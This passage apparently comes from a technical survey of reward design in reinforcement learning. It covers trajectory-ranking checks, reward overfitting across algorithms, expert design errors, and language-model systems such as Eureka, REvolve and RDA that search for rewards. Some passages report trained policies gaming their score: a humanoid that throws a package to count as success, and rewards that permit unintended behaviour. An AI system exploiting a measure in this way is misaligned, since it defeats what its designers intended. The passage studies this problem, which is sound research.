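Their example is again the self-driving car. A successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A risky driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks the risky driver above staying parked, while a person would probably rank them the other way. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If a crash earned −90, the risky driver would average 0 and tie with the parked car, and the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. Any larger penalty would raise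 it to 1.

The coefficient weights every pair equally, so a score of 0.67 could come from a reward that swaps two runs of nearly equal quality or, as here, from one that makes it worthwhile to crash on one trip in ten.

A potential leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the runs in each pair have the same starting state, or starting states drawn from the same distribution. Otherwise the potential can shift the two returns by different amounts, as it did for runs from A and B in the three-state loop.

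As with EPIC, the result depends on the data being compared. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking runs that show clearly different behaviour. They took their runs from controllers partly trained on various rewards, so their own check involved some training, but demonstrations could also be used. In the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld, scores based on 12 runs correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200.

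### Do people choose better rewards with the coefficient?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose one reward from each pair they were shown for a 4×4 version of the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld. Each practitioner worked under three conditions and could always consult a ranking of 12 runs and watch videos of them. The better reward in each pair was the one that led to higher native scores, averaged over three learning algorithms with various settings.

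| Information shown | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 |
| The rewards and the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| The rewards, the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements in choice and workload with the coefficient were statistically significant. Participants took longer on average without it, but that difference was not significant, and the times did not include the work of producing the ranking. Without the coefficient, 55% of participants did no better than chance, although three chose correctly every time.

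The ranking that stood in for an expert's opinion came from the native score, which also determined which reward was better. A real expert's ranking would be less consistent and might not match the native score, so the coefficient would probably help less.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used human judgements and a harder task, Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. The task's reward has eight weights. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better run in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Eleven practitioners saw 15 of these pairs and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. All 11 could see each run's return, and six also saw the coefficient.

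Rewards from the group with the coefficient led to successful landings 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five participants. The group with the coefficient also reported 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is what one perfect reward and four complete failures would produce. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

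### Training a reward to match the ranking

Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. In the same follow-up, Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program learn the reward from the preferences. The coefficient itself is a poor training signal. It counts pairs, so a small change in a weight usually leaves it the same. Their Soft-TAC loss replaces the count with a smooth curve:

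loss = 1 − E[y·tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))]

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets the steepness of the curve. A wrongly ranked pair can add at most 2 to the loss before averaging. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for learning from preferences, has no such limit, so a few mistaken labels can have a large influence.

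| Task | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landing success | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Hopper, native return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Reacher, native return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Soft-TAC did statistically significantly better than cross-entropy only in the racing task. In the other three tasks, both learned rewards were much worse than the default one. The racing experiment was also simpler, because the program adjusted only the weight on progress along the track and the preferences came from lap times. Soft-TAC raised that weight from 1 to 7, while cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5.

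Muslimani and colleagues proved that a reward minimises the loss exactly when it ranks every labelled pair correctly, provided the labels are error-free, the curve is very steep and the reward formula is flexible enough. The proof does not cover unlabelled pairs. A designer who fits a reward this way needs new rankings to check it, because fitting has already maximised agreement with the old ones.

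### Screening many candidates

Systems that generate rewards automatically use similar tests to decide which candidates to train on. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) tests whether successful runs score above failed ones. Successful runs tend to be shorter, so the test compares the average reward per step instead of the total.

This correction can hide a serious flaw. Suppose a robot earns 40 points when it succeeds in 50 steps and 100 points when it fails after 200 steps. The successful run has the higher average per step, 0.8 against 0.5, so the reward passes the check. But a learner that maximises total reward would do better by failing slowly, as with the survival bonuses that favour standing still.

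*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) screens candidate rewards with a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It trains agents only on the highest-scoring ones, because full training of a racing agent takes about ten days on one graphics card and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The preferences used to compute the score come from an AI model that compares agents from earlier rounds, so none are available in the first round.

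### What only training can reveal

No check on a reward formula can show whether a particular algorithm will learn from it. The G1 humanoid's reward, for instance, suited PPO but not FastTD3. A sparse reward and the same reward with a helpful potential added are at an EPIC distance of 0, yet a controller may learn quickly with the potential and hardly at all without it. A large EPIC distance does not prove a reward is bad for training either. The best reward in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment penalised thirst, which the native score ignores.

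Checks also cover only the steps and runs that someone supplied, and a controller in training may find others. In the maze experiment, the method that learned rewards from demonstrations trained a controller at the same time. With the states-only reward, that controller earned a native return of −5.4, close to the −5.2 from training on the native reward. But a controller trained from scratch on the finished reward earned −27.3. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports similar failures in rewards learned from preferences and recommends training new controllers as part of the evaluation.

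Comparing a surrogate with the native reward cannot show what the native reward leaves out. In Cart Pole, a surrogate at distance 0 from the native reward would still give the maximum score to a policy that lets the cart drift almost to the edge of the track by the last step.

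## What happens when people tune the training reward by trial and error?

Most people design a training reward by trial and error. They write a formula, train a controller on it, look at the native score, change a weight or add a term, and train again. For example, if a walking robot stands still, they cut its survival bonus, and if it then runs and falls, they raise the penalty for tilting. This usually improves the native score, but they judge every revision with the same algorithm and settings, and often in the same environment. The finished reward may work only under those conditions, and the policy that maximizes it may be one that nobody intended.

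Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Every team that described its process to Knox and colleagues in the survey of self-driving cars had done the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions a joke name for the practice, "graduate student descent", and then discusses language models that run the same loop automatically.

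### Rewards that suit only one learning context

A learning context is an algorithm, its settings and the environment. Suppose a designer tunes a reward r₁ in a few learning contexts, D₁, and people later use it in a wider range of contexts, D. Booth and colleagues call r₁ overfit to D₁ if some other reward r₂ satisfies both

E[F | r₁, D₁] > E[F | r₂, D₁] and E[F | r₁, D] < E[F | r₂, D]

where F is the native score of the trained policy. The idea comes from ordinary machine learning, in which a model is overfit if it beats a rival on the training data but loses to it on new data.

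An overfit reward is harmless to someone who needs only one controller and already has a good one, but it causes problems when reused. Suppose a researcher tunes a reward with a new algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm and sees the score drop. The component may be useful, or the reward may suit the full algorithm better because the researcher tuned it with that version.

### Comparing 5,196 rewards

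Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting in a version of the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld with 200-step episodes. The native score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Each candidate reward assigns a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The native reward, in that order, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. They chose the numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded rewards that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 candidates.

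They trained Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes, ten times per setting, with three discount factors and two learning rates. They added up the native score over all of training, so a reward that led to a good policy quickly scored higher than one that led to the same policy slowly.

Some rewards did well in one context and badly in another. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents were fed for about 47 steps per episode at γ = 0.8 but only about 6 at γ = 0.99, averaged over 1,000 further runs. This may be because penalties encourage extra exploration when estimated returns start near zero. Losing 1 point per step forever gives a discounted return of −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99, so at the higher discount factor the estimates have much further to fall and the exploration lasts longer.

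The best reward also depended on the context. It was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] for γ = 0.99 and [−1, −1, 0, 1] for γ = 0.5. Booth and colleagues found that the best reward for one context did significantly better than the top three from another in 16 of 18 tests.

Neural networks take much longer to train, so the comparison between algorithms used only 107 rewards, all written by experts. It covered Q-learning, DDQN (a variant of the Atari program DQN), and two algorithms that adjust their policies directly, PPO and A2C. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the native scores in each pair of contexts. A value of 1 means that the two contexts rank the rewards identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

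| Contexts compared | Rewards | τ |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

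A τ of 0.12 means that about 56 of every 100 pairs of rewards keep their order when the context changes, compared with 50 by chance. The rankings for PPO and A2C agreed the most, probably because the two algorithms learn in similar ways. The native reward ranked first for both.

Chance probably accounts for part of the disagreement. If many rewards perform almost equally well, ten runs each cannot rank them reliably, and τ falls even if the context makes no difference. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], for example, first scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, but when it was retested in 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still significant but only about half as large. Booth and colleagues had chosen this reward for retesting because its two scores were so far apart, and results selected for being extreme tend to shrink when repeated. The retests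 show that the performance of some rewards depends on the context, but they don't show that rankings in general are as unrelated as the table suggests.

### Thirty experts and one gridworld

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, design rewards for the same task. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could earn a $10 bonus if the resulting agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 worked on a 6×6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4×4 grid.

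All the available algorithms could learn from the native reward, yet 97% of participants added guidance to it. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Half of them pointed out a specific error at least once before changing a reward. Others were openly guessing, including one who gave a state "some arbitrary small value".

To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward that a participant had tried. They counted a participant's final reward as overfit if an earlier one beat it by more than 20,000 points with at least one algorithm. That margin equals four more fed steps per episode over 5,000 episodes. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit.

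One participant, P20, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The larger numbers alone may explain this, since a change of scale can make a neural network fail to learn.

The 68% figure is weaker evidence than the large comparison. It was measured with standard algorithms and settings instead of the participants' own, so it doesn't show whether the final reward was the better choice in the context where the participant tuned it. Some of the 15 may simply have chosen badly. Participants who tried more rewards also had more chances to count as overfit.

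The other main result doesn't depend on a learning algorithm. For all 12 placements of food and water, Booth and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it earned the same native score as the best policy for the native reward. The share of rewards that passed was 83% with food and water in adjacent corners and 47% with the two as far apart as possible. For the other 53%, even a near-optimal policy for the submitted reward earned a lower native score, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped.

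### Adding up an expert's reward

Most of these failures came from participants judging each state on its own. Participant P25 ranked the states from best to worst, giving 1.0 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1.0 to being both. This ranking is sensible for single moments, but the algorithm adds up the rewards over time.

Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the 4×4 grid. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry and never thirsty. It earns 0.3 per step, or 60 points per episode, but its native score is 0.

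An agent that sets out for the food becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. It gets there while still able to eat on only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its trips. Even these successful trips earn little:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 on average | 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9 |
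| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

The best policy for P25's reward is to drink forever. Staying at the water for 29 steps earns 8.7 points. On the other 61% of trips, the agent turns back without eating. Ignoring discounting, an agent that looks for food averages about −0.08 points per step across all trips, or −17 per episode, although it is fed for about 45 of the 200 steps.

Changing the 0.3 to −0.01 would not fix this on its own. Looking for food would then average −0.20 per step, still worse than waiting at the water, because the agent loses slightly more reward on the walk back than it gains from the meal. The −1 penalty would also have to be smaller. Another participant, P5, noticed this problem and remarked that the agent expected to be penalised on its way back to the water.

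In the study, 83% of participants ranked states this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that some states last longer than others. Booth and colleagues point out that non-experts who train agents through feedback make the same mistake. A designer can catch many such errors by finding states where the agent can stay indefinitely and multiplying the reward there by the episode length.

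Sometimes the error appears only in certain layouts. P23 told the experimenter that a positive reward for being only hungry was "not the way to go", yet submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives that state 0.5. When the food is three steps from the water, looking for food averages about 0.62 per step, more than the 0.5 for waiting at the water. When the food is nine steps away, looking for it averages only 0.39, so the agent earns more by staying at the water. A designer who tested this reward only at the shorter distance would miss the error.

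*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a general form of this problem, in which designers make sure that a reward works in the situations they have in mind, but the controller later encounters others. The paper proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a complete statement of it.

### Evidence from other tasks

The Hungry-Thirsty results come from a single gridworld. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, found a similar but more uneven pattern in Lunar Lander. They paired one reward weight with one algorithm setting, trained PPO ten times on each of 10,000 combinations of their values, and repeated this for other pairs. The best weight on distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the algorithm settings, the best weight on speed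 less so, and the best weight on tilting hardly at all. Some weights gave poor results whatever the setting, so those rewards were bad rather than overfit.

They also used a search program to tune the reward weights, the settings, or both. The scores measure performance on the task itself, such as the distance walked, and the program never used them as a training reward.

| Task | Neither tuned | Weights only | Settings only | Both |
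|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Wiping a table, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an algorithm that reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for varied actions. For the humanoid, tuning the reward and the algorithm's settings together clearly beat tuning either alone. For the ant, tuning the settings alone was enough. A designer who adjusts only the reward, as most people do, may therefore miss much of the possible improvement.

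Whether a reward works for a robot also depends on the learning algorithm. The reward for the G1 humanoid produced a natural walk with PPO but not with the FastTD3 algorithm. *FastTD3* reports that the stronger penalties that suited FastTD3 failed with PPO, which trained slowly and produced a robot that walked too slowly to be useful.

More recent work suggests that the algorithm is sometimes the problem. SAC had long done worse than PPO on walking robots, where designers usually tune the reward with PPO. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) kept those rewards and modified SAC instead. Their version starts with small movements around the robot's default pose and bases its action limits on the joints. It doesn't treat running out of time as a failure, and it passes rewards back five steps at a time. With these changes, SAC matched PPO on five four-legged robots and beat it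 on two humanoids.

So a reward that seemed to suit only PPO in the earlier results may work with another algorithm once its faults are fixed. The short humanoid reward by Seo and colleagues, which worked with three algorithms, also supports this. However, Sabatini and colleagues measured success by the training reward. They also report that a high return on the G1 did not always mean natural movement, the same difference that *FastTD3* had found between algorithms.

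### How the native score becomes a target

The designer uses the native score to choose which training reward to keep, even though no individual controller is trained on it. Over many revisions, the designer is searching by hand for the reward that produces the highest native score, which is the reward design problem described earlier.

Choosing the reward whose policy tests best makes the winning score too high. Suppose a designer tries 20 rewards that all lead to policies with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each policy in ten episodes. The best of the 20 will succeed in about 79% of its episodes on average, by luck. In new episodes, that policy would succeed about 50% of the time. The same thing happens when the designer picks the best of 20 checkpoints, the copies of the policy saved during one training run.

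Running more test episodes reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't help when the native score gives credit for behavior the designer doesn't want. Rewards that produce that behavior will score well every time, and the designer will tend to keep them. In Cart Pole, for instance, the native score doesn't penalize the cart for drifting, so the search can keep a reward that allows it.

### Evaluating a trained policy

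Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one that serves as a setting to help the algorithm learn. In practice, this means recording the return under each for the same test episodes throughout training, discounting only if the native score does.

Recording both the surrogate return and the native score helps to locate a fault. From a native score of 0 alone, P25 could not tell whether the agent had learned nothing or learned the wrong thing. The surrogate return of 60 shows that it learned the wrong thing, because the intended behaviour would earn about −17. When a policy with a poor native score earns more surrogate reward than the intended behaviour, the reward needs to change. If it earns less, the learner has not yet found the better policy, and the designer should first check the algorithm, its settings or the training time. A rough hand-written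 controller is often good enough to stand in for the intended behaviour in this comparison.

The designer should also report which return was used to choose the checkpoint. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 choices made in such systems, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the checkpoint with the highest surrogate return instead of the last one. This doesn't use the native score, so the checkpoint's native score isn't inflated by selecting for lucky results. But if the surrogate is badly wrong, the policy with the highest surrogate return may be the worst one. A designer who picks by native score instead needs to test the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes.

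New training runs matter as much as new episodes, because the same reward can lead to different policies from different random seeds. Dierkes and colleagues judged each candidate on three seeds during the search, then retrained the winners on ten others. They also tried subtracting the standard deviation of a policy's score from its average. For the humanoid trained with SAC, this cut the variation from 12% of the average to 1% without lowering the typical score.

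If other people will use the reward, or if it will be used to compare algorithms, the designer should retrain with at least one different algorithm. That algorithm also needs some tuning, or its faults will look like faults in the reward. The designer should also vary the environment and include the hardest layouts, since those exposed the most errors in the study of experts.

Finally, the designer should keep some native evaluations out of the tuning loop, such as a few layouts, terrains or commanded speeds tested only at the end. If the designer revises the reward after a poor result on one of these tests, that test has become part of the tuning, and the next version needs a new one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a similar check on a whole reward-design system. The researchers tried 24 versions of their system on four robot-arm tasks, then compared the result with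 other systems on 21 tasks. Their system's ranking held when they excluded those four tasks, and again when they excluded all seven used at any point in development.

Held-out tests of this kind still use the native score, so they cannot measure anything that score leaves out. In the same work, two of the researchers watched the finished policies and found that those with higher scores did not reliably behave as intended.

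## Can language models find a good training reward?

Language models can write training rewards that lead to higher native scores than rewards written by experts. They use the same trial and error as people, but with many more trials. A program prompts the model for several formulas, trains a controller on each, and prompts it for revisions of the one that worked best. Most of these systems choose the best formula by its controller's native score, as people do when they tune rewards by hand.

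### Reward search before language models

The 2009 Hungry-Thirsty experiment tested every reward on a coarse grid of values. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the grid with genetic programming, which mutates and recombines a population of small programs and favours those that score well. Each program calculated a reward from the agent's hunger and thirst. The best program beat the winner of the grid search because it could use values that were not on the grid. Adding the agent's position as an input helped slightly, and adding up to four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only a little.

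Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, expected searching for a reward function to be most useful when agents face many different environments, when the environment changes, or when agents have short lives. The gain was slight in a fixed gridworld and larger when the environment changed or the agents' lives were short.

Genetic programming trains new agents for every candidate reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead improved the reward during a single agent's lifetime. Their agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, so changing a reward parameter can change its actions. The method calculates how each parameter affects the probability of the chosen action, then shifts the parameters to make actions that preceded native reward more likely.

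They tested the method on the bird that hunts for worms in three corridors. With a separate reward parameter for every action in every state, agents approached the best possible native score at every planning depth. When the agent's model of the world left out the walls between corridors, agents still approached that score, but learning took more than ten times as long. The method works only if the designer can calculate how the agent's planning responds to the reward.

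AutoRL, a system from Google, tuned reward weights on a much larger scale. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018) first searched for the weights that made a robot perform best on the true navigation task, then kept that reward and searched for a better neural network. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied the weight search to four MuJoCo tasks. It trained up to 1,000 agents per task, 100 at a time, and used the finished runs to choose the next weights.

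Tuning the weights helped only a little on the simpler tasks. On the humanoid, with distance as the native score and SAC as the algorithm, tuning the weights beat tuning the algorithm's settings by 489%. The choice of native score also affected how the humanoid moved. On a task where it had to stand up, searching for a high standard return made it jump and fall repeatedly, while searching for height made it rise steadily to just above a kneeling position.

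AutoRL can reweight reward terms but cannot add one that the designer left out. Genetic programming can add new terms, but it starts from random programs and has no built-in knowledge of robots. A language model can generate sensible terms from the start.

### Eureka's loop

Eureka, the system by Ma and colleagues, repeats the following steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the environment code that defines the states and actions. Any existing reward code is removed first.
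2. It writes 16 reward programs, each of which returns a total and the value of every term.
3. PPO trains a policy on each program that runs.
4. Eureka keeps the program whose policy has the highest native score.
5. A script lists how the winner's reward terms and native score changed during training.
6. GPT-4 reads the winning program and this list, then writes 16 revised programs.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 programs, for up to 400 candidates. Writing 16 programs at once also protects against bugs. If each had an 80% chance of failing to run, all 16 would fail only about 3% of the time.

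The list of term values matters because a native score alone shows that a reward failed but not why. If one term stays flat while the others rise, the model can rescale or replace it. Without the list, the average normalised score fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator.

Ma and colleagues give an example of these revisions for a robot hand that has to turn an object. The first version of the reward added the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip, which rewarded the hand for staying away from the object. A revision replaced this term with exp(−10d), which is highest when a fingertip touches the object.

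The revised program also adds a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5, but the penalty shrinks as the speed rises, from 0.2 just above the threshold to about 0.016 at a speed of 1. Eureka has no step that would detect this flaw, because it evaluates a formula only by the native score of the policy trained on it.

By that measure, Eureka beat the expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The result is more impressive because the benchmark's PPO settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards. Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, so a lucky training run cannot explain the result, but Eureka had chosen its rewards using the same native score that they then used for the comparison.

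Ma and colleagues also tried giving Eureka a human-written reward to revise in the first round. On every task they tried, the revised reward beat both the human reward and the one Eureka wrote from scratch. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

A run of Eureka in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows how much rewards from a single round can differ. The task was to press a button with a simulated robot arm. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors, and PPO trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of test episodes and the worst in none, so a designer who asked for only one reward could have received one whose policy never succeeded. Eureka kept the best reward, which had terms for reaching, pressing and centring, and sent it back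 to the model for revision.

### REvolve: people choose the winner

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, object to Eureka's need for a native score. They argue that a designer who could write a good score for a task could write a good reward about as easily. This argument is more convincing for driving than for lifting a cube, where success is simple to test and the hard part is guiding the learner towards it.

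In REvolve, people watch pairs of 30- to 40-second videos and choose the better behaviour. The Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, turns their choices into scores. The viewers also mark what they liked and what needs work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises a reward.

REvolve also keeps many rewards rather than only the best one, and divides them into 13 groups, called islands, that evolve mostly separately. To make a new reward, GPT-4 either changes one term of an existing reward or combines the best terms of two. The new reward joins its island if its score is at least the island's average. A reward that is mediocre as a whole can therefore stay in the island, and GPT-4 can reuse its one good term in a later reward.

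Hazra and colleagues gave Eureka the same kind of human feedback as REvolve and asked new viewers to compare the final policies. For driving, REvolve was rated 1575 and Eureka 1499, so viewers would be expected to prefer REvolve about 61% of the time. For a running humanoid, the ratings were 1586 and 1557, or about 54%. Each method had only two training seeds, so the smaller gap could easily be chance. Both methods were rated lower when they used an automatic score instead of human feedback.

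One round of the search for driving took about 50 hours on 16 graphics cards, and improvement levelled off by the fifth of seven rounds.

The best driving reward also worked less well in new surroundings. In heavier traffic, a car retrained with this reward lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while a human driver completed all 1,000. Even so, the hand-written driving score was 0.68 for the car and 0.75 for the human. In a search that relied on this score, fixing the problem would have improved the result only slightly, which supports the objection to automatic scores.

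### The Reward Design Agent: a model watches the videos

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replaced the human viewers with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Their system, RDA, never uses the native score during the search.

In one task, a humanoid must walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a term for each subtask. After training, the model uses videos of each policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains each score. RDA keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score, then uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the reward.

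In one round, the humanoid moved the package by leaning on it with its torso. The model scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and described the contact as weak. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the weaker of the two hands' contact signals, so pushing brought no reward unless both hands touched the package. Eureka's numerical feedback could not have revealed this problem if the package still reached the target.

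Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. To measure alignment, they used GPT-4.1 to rate videos on how well the behaviour followed the instruction, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
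|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Expert-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

RDA and Eureka performed similarly on the tabletop tasks. On the humanoid tasks, RDA followed instructions better than Eureka but succeeded less often. Eureka's humanoid sometimes threw the package to the target, which counts as success.

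Most of RDA's advantage over Eureka came from analyzing the videos. On two of the hardest tasks, Eureka averaged 0.31 for alignment and 0.50 for success. Starting each policy from the previous round's best one raised these to 0.35 and 0.55, and adding video analysis raised them to 0.82 and 0.83. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised success to 1.00 but barely changed alignment.

RDA's alignment scores are probably too high, because GPT-5 guided its search and another vision-language model from the same company graded the result. If both models overlook the same fault, the search gets no signal to fix it and the score does not fall. The improvement in success on the two hard tasks is more reliable, since the simulator measured it.

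Judging from video also gets harder as policies improve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared a model's and human raters' ratings of task completion with benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. On high-scoring policies, the model's ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, and the human ratings by about 0.23. On low-scoring policies, the model was as accurate as the human raters. A search that relies on such a judge may therefore stop improving once its policies are fairly good.

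### Six methods under the same conditions

Papers on automatic reward design use different language models, tasks and training budgets, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a shared implementation of 14 published methods, and compared six of them. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. The sixth, CARD, trained on one reward per round and used about a tenth as much simulated experience.

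Only RDA worked without native feedback. Most of the others, including an automated version of REvolve, ranked candidates by the environment's native reward or success test.

REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came behind RDA on the fourth, HumanoidBench. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than expected given its much smaller budget. RDA's results were uneven on HumanoidBench and on Assistax, a set of care tasks such as feeding and scratching an itch, possibly because success in these tasks is hard to see on video.

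These were smaller versions of the original systems, with eight candidates per round instead of 16 for Eureka and three islands instead of 13 for REvolve. The results may also be similar because the systems used the same language model, and a strong model may write good rewards whatever procedure it is used in.

Later rounds of revision added less and less. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and revisions mainly changed the weights. Revision also did not bring the rewards closer to the environment's native reward. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance to the native reward started at about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and rose slightly over five rounds. Across the tasks, this distance had almost no correlation with the benchmark score. EPIC can detect a badly wrong reward, but it helped little in choosing among these reasonable ones.

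A designer with a fixed budget can test many rewards in one round or revise a few over several rounds. With 16 candidates in total, the choice made little difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On three harder tasks, testing all 16 in one round did worst, so feedback from earlier rounds was useful there.

### Thirty design choices and two simple recipes

BIRD's test of 30 design choices added each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. The four that clearly helped were:

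- keeping the policy checkpoint with the highest surrogate return
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

If none of the 30 had any effect, chance alone would make fewer than one look clearly helpful on average, so at least some of these benefits are probably real.

Several choices that earlier papers had emphasised had no clear benefit, including showing the model the environment's source code, reporting each reward term separately and evolving rewards on islands. They may still be useful. With nine tasks and five seeds per task, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and Eureka's large gain from reporting each term came with GPT-4, a much weaker model. REvolve, which uses islands, also did best in the main comparison, so islands may help only in combination with its other features.

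The researchers then built their own method by revising RDA, and stopped at the 24th configuration, which beat RDA's success rate by 0.21 on the development tasks. This method, ERA-U, makes five additions to RDA:

- The model describes its design before writing the code.
- Training keeps the checkpoint with the highest surrogate return.
- The judge gives a continuous score, and does so twice.
- The judge sees numerical states as well as video.
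- The current best reward stays in place until another beats it.

One feature they tried and dropped was a check, before training, that each reward scored an expert demonstration higher than random behaviour. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Rewards from a strong language model seem to almost always pass such a basic test, so it no longer separates good rewards from bad ones.

A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the environment's own reward instead of the judge's rating. In the combined ranking over 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. However, older methods had the highest average score on seven of the 20 tasks that remained after excluding one that every method solved.

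ERA-U placed second even though its searches never used the native score. However, the researchers used that score to choose among the 24 configurations, so it still influenced the method's design. Someone without a native score could use the finished method but could not have developed it this way.

These results suggest that elaborate search procedures are often not worth adding without testing whether they help, and that a few simple choices can matter more. But the strongest published method, REvolve, is one of the more complex, so this doesn't show that simpler methods are always better. The results also come from simulated robots and a single reward-writing model.

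The ranking compares benchmark scores, so it does not show whether the policies behaved as intended. If the score rewards unintended behaviour, a better search procedure finds that behaviour more reliably.

### Habitats: rewards without a given task

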